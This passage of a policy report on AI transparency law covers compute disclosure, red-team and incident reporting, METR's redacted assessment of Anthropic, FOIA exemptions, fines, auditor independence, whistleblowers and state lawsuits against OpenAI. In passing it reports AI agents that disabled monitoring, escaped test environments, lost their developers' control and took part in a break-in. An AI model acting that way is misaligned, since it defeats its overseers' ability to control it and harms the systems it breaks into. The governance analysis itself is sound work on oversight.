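If r is 20, Larch has about 1.6 × 10^12 active parameters, and if r is 100, it has about 7 × 10^11. The rival can use the size to estimate what Larch costs to run and how far its developer could cut prices. That estimate is useful to a competitor, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

A breakdown of the total would reveal more. If reinforcement learning had risen from a tenth of the developer's compute to half, rivals would learn which methods it now thought worth paying for. A figure published at the start of training would also reveal a model months before its release. Attackers and plaintiffs would learn very little from any of these figures.

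Publishing a range instead of an exact figure protects the developer fairly well. A tenfold range, such as 10^26 to 10^27, adds another factor of about three (the square root of ten) to the uncertainty about the model's size. But it also hides about 18 months of growth in the largest runs, so researchers could not use it to check whether a threshold still works. They eventually need the exact figure. A year after release, it would probably be of little use to rivals, because the largest runs under way would be about five times as large.

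### What red-team results and incident reports give away

A rival that reads a red-team report learns how capable the model is and how the testers worked. Sharing the testers' methods is mostly beneficial. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. She finds that system cards and risk reports rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method. Treating every testing method as a trade secret would reduce that detail further. Test questions are an exception and can be kept confidential, since a later model could be trained on them.

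The testers' report could also help someone sue the developer. After the September break-in, the hospital's lawyers would want the report on Larch because it shows that the developer knew about a serious weakness before it sold the model. The developer would prefer to keep the report private, but the risk of a lawsuit also gives it a good reason to fix the weakness before launch.

Incident reports are the most sensitive of the three tools. They can reveal to rivals what an unreleased model can do and how a company uses its agents. They can also help attackers by describing an unfixed weakness, sometimes in the victim's systems. The victim should therefore be able to ask for details about its defences to be removed.

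A record of what the company knew and when is valuable to a plaintiff, but Hoefer adds that it can also help courts distinguish a foreseeable failure from a new one, which could sometimes favor the company. American aviation law has a compromise that would suit AI. Litigants may not use the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can use the investigators' factual reports. An AI law could similarly keep a company's analysis of its mistakes out of damages suits while leaving the logs, emails and dates available. Protecting those too would leave victims worse off than if the company had never filed a report.

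### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research explained most of the increase. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also interviewed staff, while the company was preparing to go public.

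According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of METR's case. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even this disclosure was difficult, because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed the confidential information.

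The evidence that remained public leaves a lot of room for doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR's main analysis used an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only the index could therefore believe that the pace of progress had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled. METR had more evidence, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

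Anthropic gave its reasons for the redactions in a letter to a British parliamentary committee. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, writes that the redacted information is "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. The argument concerns safety as well as money, since Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. If the redacted pages describe a technique that speeds up research, publishing them would speed up the whole industry. White also accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

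Cotra makes the best case for the other side, in an essay written before the assessment came out. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and companies can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Outside scientists also can't contribute much to safety standards without seeing the evidence. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, which would interest lawmakers but also rivals trying to overcome those bottlenecks.

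Anthropic's reasons are less convincing for its August risk report. Brinsa compares the public and private versions. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under two and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

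Anthropic should have said in the public version that it was unsure whether its speed-up exceeded a factor of two. That doubt was not a trade secret that could help a competitor build a better model, and publishing it would not have created a security risk. Outsiders know about it only because Anthropic let METR read both the public version and the full one. METR had done something similar in March, when its review of Anthropic's sabotage report covered the redactions in the public version. A disclosure law could make this routine by requiring someone who has read the full text to state whether the cuts change its meaning.

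The number of redactions is a poor guide to a company's openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic redacted nothing from their work, although it could have vetoed publication. But their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal risk report. The METR team that saw far more of Anthropic's confidential information so had more to leave out.

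The British committee asked for the unredacted assessment, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. The committee's chair replied the same day. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts a case for not publishing commercial secrets but argues that the company can still show them to the committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December.

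Byrne has the better argument, because Anthropic's stated worry is about other developers, and members of Parliament do not build AI models. But each extra copy of the report could be stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers tried and failed in May to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. The committee could reduce the risk by reading the report in a secure room without taking copies, or by asking the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, to read it and brief members.

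### Who should see what, and when

| Tool | Audience | Detail | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Regulator | Exact total, counting method and breakdown | Estimate at the start of training, final figure at the end |
| Training compute | Public | Tenfold range, then the total and counting method | Range at release, total a year later |
| Red-team results | Regulator | Everything, with weapons details kept on the developer's premises | None after testing ends |
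| Red-team results | Public | Short notice, then a report without working attacks | Notice at release, report within 45 days of the end of testing |
| Severe incident | Regulator | Short notice, then causes, with original logs on request | 72 hours for the notice, 60 days for the rest |
| Severe incident | Other developers | How it happened and how to prevent a repeat | One week, if they share the danger |
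| Severe incident | Public | Account that names the company and leaves out unfixed weaknesses | 60 days |
| Near misses | Public | Lessons and totals without names | Yearly |

Regulators need the compute estimate early for advance warning, and they need the counting method and breakdown to compare developers' totals. The public does not need the breakdown, which reveals the most about strategy, and can wait a year for the total.

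The regulator should get the red-team findings before release, while it can still ask questions about the launch. Officials can inspect weapons prompts at the developer's offices, since a government archive of them would attract spies. The public needs the notice when the model goes on sale. The 45-day publication deadline matches CERT/CC's deadline for software flaws.

**Incidents.** The 72 hours come from New York's law and the 60 days from the NRC's deadline for written reports. OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face break-in well within 60 days, but other companies need a warning sooner if their agents might do the same thing. NASA's analysts read each pilot's report within five working days, which suggests that a warning within a week is feasible. The public account should name the company so customers can tell whether they are using the model involved.

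Near misses need more protection, but yearly totals hide less from rivals than from the public. Suppose a report counts 14 escapes from test environments, and only two companies run agents that could have caused them. A company that had nine of them can work out that the other had five. With so few developers, an annual report should combine categories until at least three or four companies contribute to each number.

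Annual totals also can't replace detailed reports to government. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes both. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had automated their research and report material changes within four business days, and the government would publish an aggregate report each year. Under such a law, American officials would receive much of the kind of information that Anthropic withheld from the British committee, without having to ask for it.

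Published versions also need rules for redaction. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Department set standards for the justifications. One useful standard would be an expiry date. A company could redact a compute figure for a year, or the details of a jailbreak until it had fixed the flaw, and would then have to restore the text or justify the redaction again.

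### What American law keeps from the public

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal agency records. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information". From 1974, under *National Parks v. Morton*, an agency could usually withhold such information only if releasing it would probably make similar information harder to obtain or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

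*Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) was about reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had given the NRC on condition that the agency not pass them on. An advocacy group had requested them in 1984. The federal appeals court in Washington kept the older test for information that companies had to provide, but created an easier one for volunteered information, which an agency could now withhold if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. The judges reasoned that companies would volunteer less if the government published what it received.

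The advocacy group feared that agencies and companies would keep information secret by agreeing to treat its submission as voluntary, even when the agency could have demanded it. The court replied that FOIA does not require agencies to use their powers to maximize public disclosure. Four of the eleven judges, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissented.

The Supreme Court removed much of the difference between information submitted to the government under compulsion and information submitted voluntarily in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much individual shops received in food stamps. The lower courts ordered the data's release because they found it would not cause the shops substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and reversed, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily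 and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether the assurance is essential. Three justices would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

*Argus Leader* makes it easier for companies to hide embarrassing facts. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit had said that embarrassing publicity did not count as competitive harm. Under *Argus Leader*, whether a company usually keeps the information private matters more than whether disclosure would cause harm, and companies usually keep their failures private.

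Two other rules limit the fourth exemption. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency can normally withhold information only if it foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. The federal appeals court in New York held in 2022 that, for the fourth exemption, those interests are the supplier's commercial or financial ones. In a 2023 case about suppliers of an execution drug, the federal appeals court in Washington held that information isn't "commercial" merely because its release would have commercial consequences. A developer's account of an agent that escaped from a test might therefore fall outside the exemption, although the courts had treated the nuclear institute's reports as commercial.

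It would be better for Congress to settle this in an AI law, by listing what officials must publish and when, than to leave it to years of lawsuits. FOIA would not have helped anyone obtain METR's unredacted assessment from METR or Anthropic, because it covers only federal records. But FOIA doesn't entitle agencies to withhold records from Congress, so if a federal agency held a copy, American lawmakers would be in a stronger position than Byrne.

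### Does secrecy make companies more candid?

The main argument for confidential reporting is still the one the court accepted in 1992, that people say more when their words won't be published in a newspaper or used in court. This argument is convincing in the case of an engineer who reports a near miss that nobody else has noticed.

The case for confidentiality is much weaker for a severe incident that the law requires a company to report. The government can demand the facts and compare them with logs, so it depends less on the company's goodwill. Secrecy can also harm people outside the company. If Larch's developer tells only a regulator about a working attack on its safeguards, the hospital has no reason to watch its network more closely.

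Publicity can also improve an investigation. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, outside experts analysed the facts and worked out what was missing. Arnold and Llerena note that many of the questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. A confidential report would have reached fewer people who knew what to ask. A company that expects such scrutiny may well write a more guarded report, so regulators have good reason to get the original logs as well as the company's account.

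### Reports that stay in one office

California's public-records exemption covers incident reports, employee reports and summaries of internal-use risks in full, including parts that are merely embarrassing. Officials may share the incident and employee reports with other parts of government. The internal-use summaries are not on the list of documents they may share, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them, even though the summaries may contain the earliest warnings about an unreleased model.

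Arnold and Llerena object to similar limits in Illinois because federal agencies will usually be better able than a state office to handle a threat to national security. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports through a secure channel, moving information in the other direction.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. Deletion leaves less to steal, but officials should keep the compute figures they will need to review the threshold. The EU's general law on access to documents also protects commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. California's exemption for AI reports has no such balancing test.

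Article 78(5) also allows the Commission and EU countries to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, as long as they have an agreement that protects it. Arnold and Llerena expect the European AI Office to receive reports that would be useful to American officials. Without such an agreement, those officials might have to wait for a company to volunteer information that the AI Office already had.

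## Enforcement: late, missing and misleading reports

Sharing reports among more governments achieves little if a company has filed a false report or none at all. Officials need a way to detect this, and the company needs to expect worse consequences for hiding a problem than for admitting it.

### How outsiders could discover a false report

Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model, told officials that it had used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American threshold, when the true figure was 3 × 10^26. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the real training run took about 208 million chip-hours, but the false figure would account for only about 62 million. Renting the other 146 million would have cost about $290 million.

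If the developer rented its chips, an inspector could check its account against invoices and usage records kept independently by the cloud provider. A developer that owned its data centres could more easily claim that the chips had been serving customers. Sales records and electricity bills would show how many chips were running but not what they were doing, so the inspector would still need the developer's training logs. No government routinely compares developers' accounts with such records.

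Red-team results are easier to check because the testers keep their own copy. They can compare it with the developer's transparency report, but their contract may stop them from telling anyone about a difference. METR was free to say whether Anthropic's redactions affected its findings, but only because Anthropic had agreed to this. If outside red teams had to send their findings to the government and the developer at the same time, as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would, officials could compare those findings with the developer's report without waiting for a tester to accuse a client. Officials would also need a short notice on the day testing began, or they might never learn that a report was missing.

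Incidents are harder to check. Hugging Face noticed the break-in on its own systems, but Larch's failed login had no victim, so it could be discovered only from the logs or the engineer. An inspector could read a random sample of logs. If a company hid ten incidents on different days and the inspector read the logs for 5 percent of days, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With 80 incidents, it would be about 98 percent. A company could hide one incident fairly easily but would struggle to hide many, provided that its logs were complete and the inspector could recognise an incident in them.

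California has no such inspections, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned in 2025 that the state might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The state can get some information by asking companies directly. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number came from an investigation by the attorney general, not from the incident reporting line.

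### When a fine costs less than a delay

A fine of $1 million with a 10 percent chance of detection has an expected cost of $100,000. A developer with yearly revenue of $500 million, California's threshold for a large developer, takes in about $9.6 million a week. If reporting a problem delayed the developer's next model by a week and cost it 2 percent of that week's revenue, the developer would lose about $192,000, almost twice the expected fine.

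For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the same delay would cost about $19 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation could not outweigh that even if the state caught every offender. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day counts as a separate violation, so a report missing for 200 days could bring a fine of up to $200 million. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected cost would be $20 million, slightly more than the cost of the delay. Europe's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion, with an expected cost of $150 million at the same chance of detection.

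These are maximum fines, and a court may well impose less. But a company that hides an incident also risks lawsuits and losing customers, which could easily cost it more than California's fine.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill bans knowingly inaccurate or misleading statements in a transparency report, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban does not mention incident reports, though the general federal law against lying to the government would probably cover those.

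### The incentive not to look

If a company has to report only the risks it finds, it can avoid reporting by not looking for them. Suppose a thorough test has a 20 percent chance of finding a problem that would cause the $19 million delay. The test then costs the company an average of $3.8 million in delay, while skipping it costs nothing.

ARI points out that under SB 53, a developer could in effect state in its safety framework that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The developer could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of the framework.

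Arnold and Llerena's proposed minimum requirements for risk assessments would make it harder to avoid a report this way. A duty to test is also easier to enforce than a duty to report what the test found, because officials can see at once that a test is missing. If officials always noticed, a $4 million fine would be enough to deter the company in this example from skipping the test. But once the company had found a problem, deterring it from hiding the result would require a fine of more than $190 million, assuming a 10 percent chance of detection.

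A company could still run the required test badly, and a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by having the Commerce Department write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. California may also set baseline standards for all AI companies, under recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

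Arnold and Llerena would also allow companies to combine reports and remove names, so that the law doesn't punish those that search hardest for problems. This makes sense for minor events, but after a severe one the regulator needs to know which company to question.

### Who would do the checking

California's Office of Emergency Services can't fine anyone. Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, and New York will divide the roles similarly. The European AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents, and the Commission can fine a developer that answers with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

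Public information on these offices' staff and budgets is scarce. How many people they need depends mostly on whether they only read the reports or also check them. Ten large developers filing quarterly summaries would produce 40 a year. If two people spent a week on each, two full-time employees could read them all. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about ten weeks. If a team of four did similar work at each of the ten developers once a year, it would take 400 person-weeks, or about nine full-time experts.

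Nine people is a modest number for a government to hire, but AI companies want the same people. One contributor to the Carnegie study of SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

Officials also need the power to investigate. Arnold and Llerena note that authorities often don't know which details they need until after a serious event, so no reporting form can ask for everything in advance.

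### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Private auditors could do some of this work. In 2026 California passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both. The November recommendations would go further and require independent testing throughout training, development and release.

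An auditor that depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient. This problem could be worse than in ordinary accounting because there are so few frontier developers. A firm that audited five of them for similar fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left over a harsh report, and it might not find a replacement. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but donations could hardly fund yearly audits of every large developer. It also seems fair for the companies creating the risk to pay for the checks.

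Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer and its yearly auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The audit report would have to list the people who worked on it, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used. The Commerce Department would write separate rules on conflicts and funding for the licensed verifiers that would assess the largest developers. The department could also order a new assessment to see whether another team reached the same result. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how independent the verifiers were.

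The most useful safeguard may be the threat of a verifier losing its licence. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier could show that it had found the problem and recommended a good enough repair that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a financial reason to be strict.

But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. Even with a fixed fee, a verifier could be lenient in the hope of keeping a client. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms might take on the work without some protection, but this much protection would remove one of their main reasons to be careful.

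It would be better for the Commerce Department to collect the fees and assign a verifier to each developer for a few years at a time. Developers could no longer pick the team that knew their systems best, but a new team would have time to learn those systems and could write a harsh report without losing the contract.

### What staff can add

Employees can report decisions that no log records, such as a manager's choice to skip a test or call an incident minor. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Outsiders would find such a claim very hard to prove without documents or testimony from inside the company.

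SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

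The engineer who noticed Larch's failed login was repairing a program, so the law might not cover that engineer. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe is a legal violation, but the login attempt may not have broken any law.

The narrower protection could make hidden incidents much less likely to be detected. Suppose five people know that their company has hidden an incident, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 41 percent. If only one of the five is protected and the other four each have a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance falls to 17 percent. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that protecting everyone who might see an incident is a cheap way to improve enforcement.

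An employee who sends a tip may have seen only part of what happened or misunderstood it. Officials should therefore treat the tip as a reason to ask for the logs, not as proof.

### The first lawsuits

No frontier AI reporting law appears to have led to a penalty yet. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, the European Commission has not opened formal proceedings, and no fine under SB 53 has become public.

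California has turned to older laws. In late September, the state served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of its ongoing investigation into the Hugging Face break-in (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued the company on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

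Smalley explains that the case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair and unlawful business practices, and on the law of public nuisance. Bonta wants the court to stop the practices, order the return of money people lost because of them, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds that the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53, and the state had already said the break-in did not meet that law's reporting threshold.

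The size of the penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the total would be $200,000. If it decided that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each one, the total would be $2.5 billion. An order to change how the company tests its models could matter more than either sum.

OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also points to the technical and independent reports it published after the break-in. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

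According to Boone, the complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival's lawyers might conclude that publishing less is safer. But OpenAI is also in court partly for what it allegedly withheld, so publishing less is risky too.

Other states have also sued OpenAI under general laws. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists deceptive trade practices, negligence, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation among Florida's ten counts. At least eight other states have accused the company of harming children and giving dangerous advice. These cases mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, so they are unlikely to establish what a frontier developer must report.

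The Midas Project's complaint about missing risk tiers, which OpenAI disputes, might make a simpler first case under SB 53. The attorney general could argue it largely from public documents and would not have to show that anyone was hurt.
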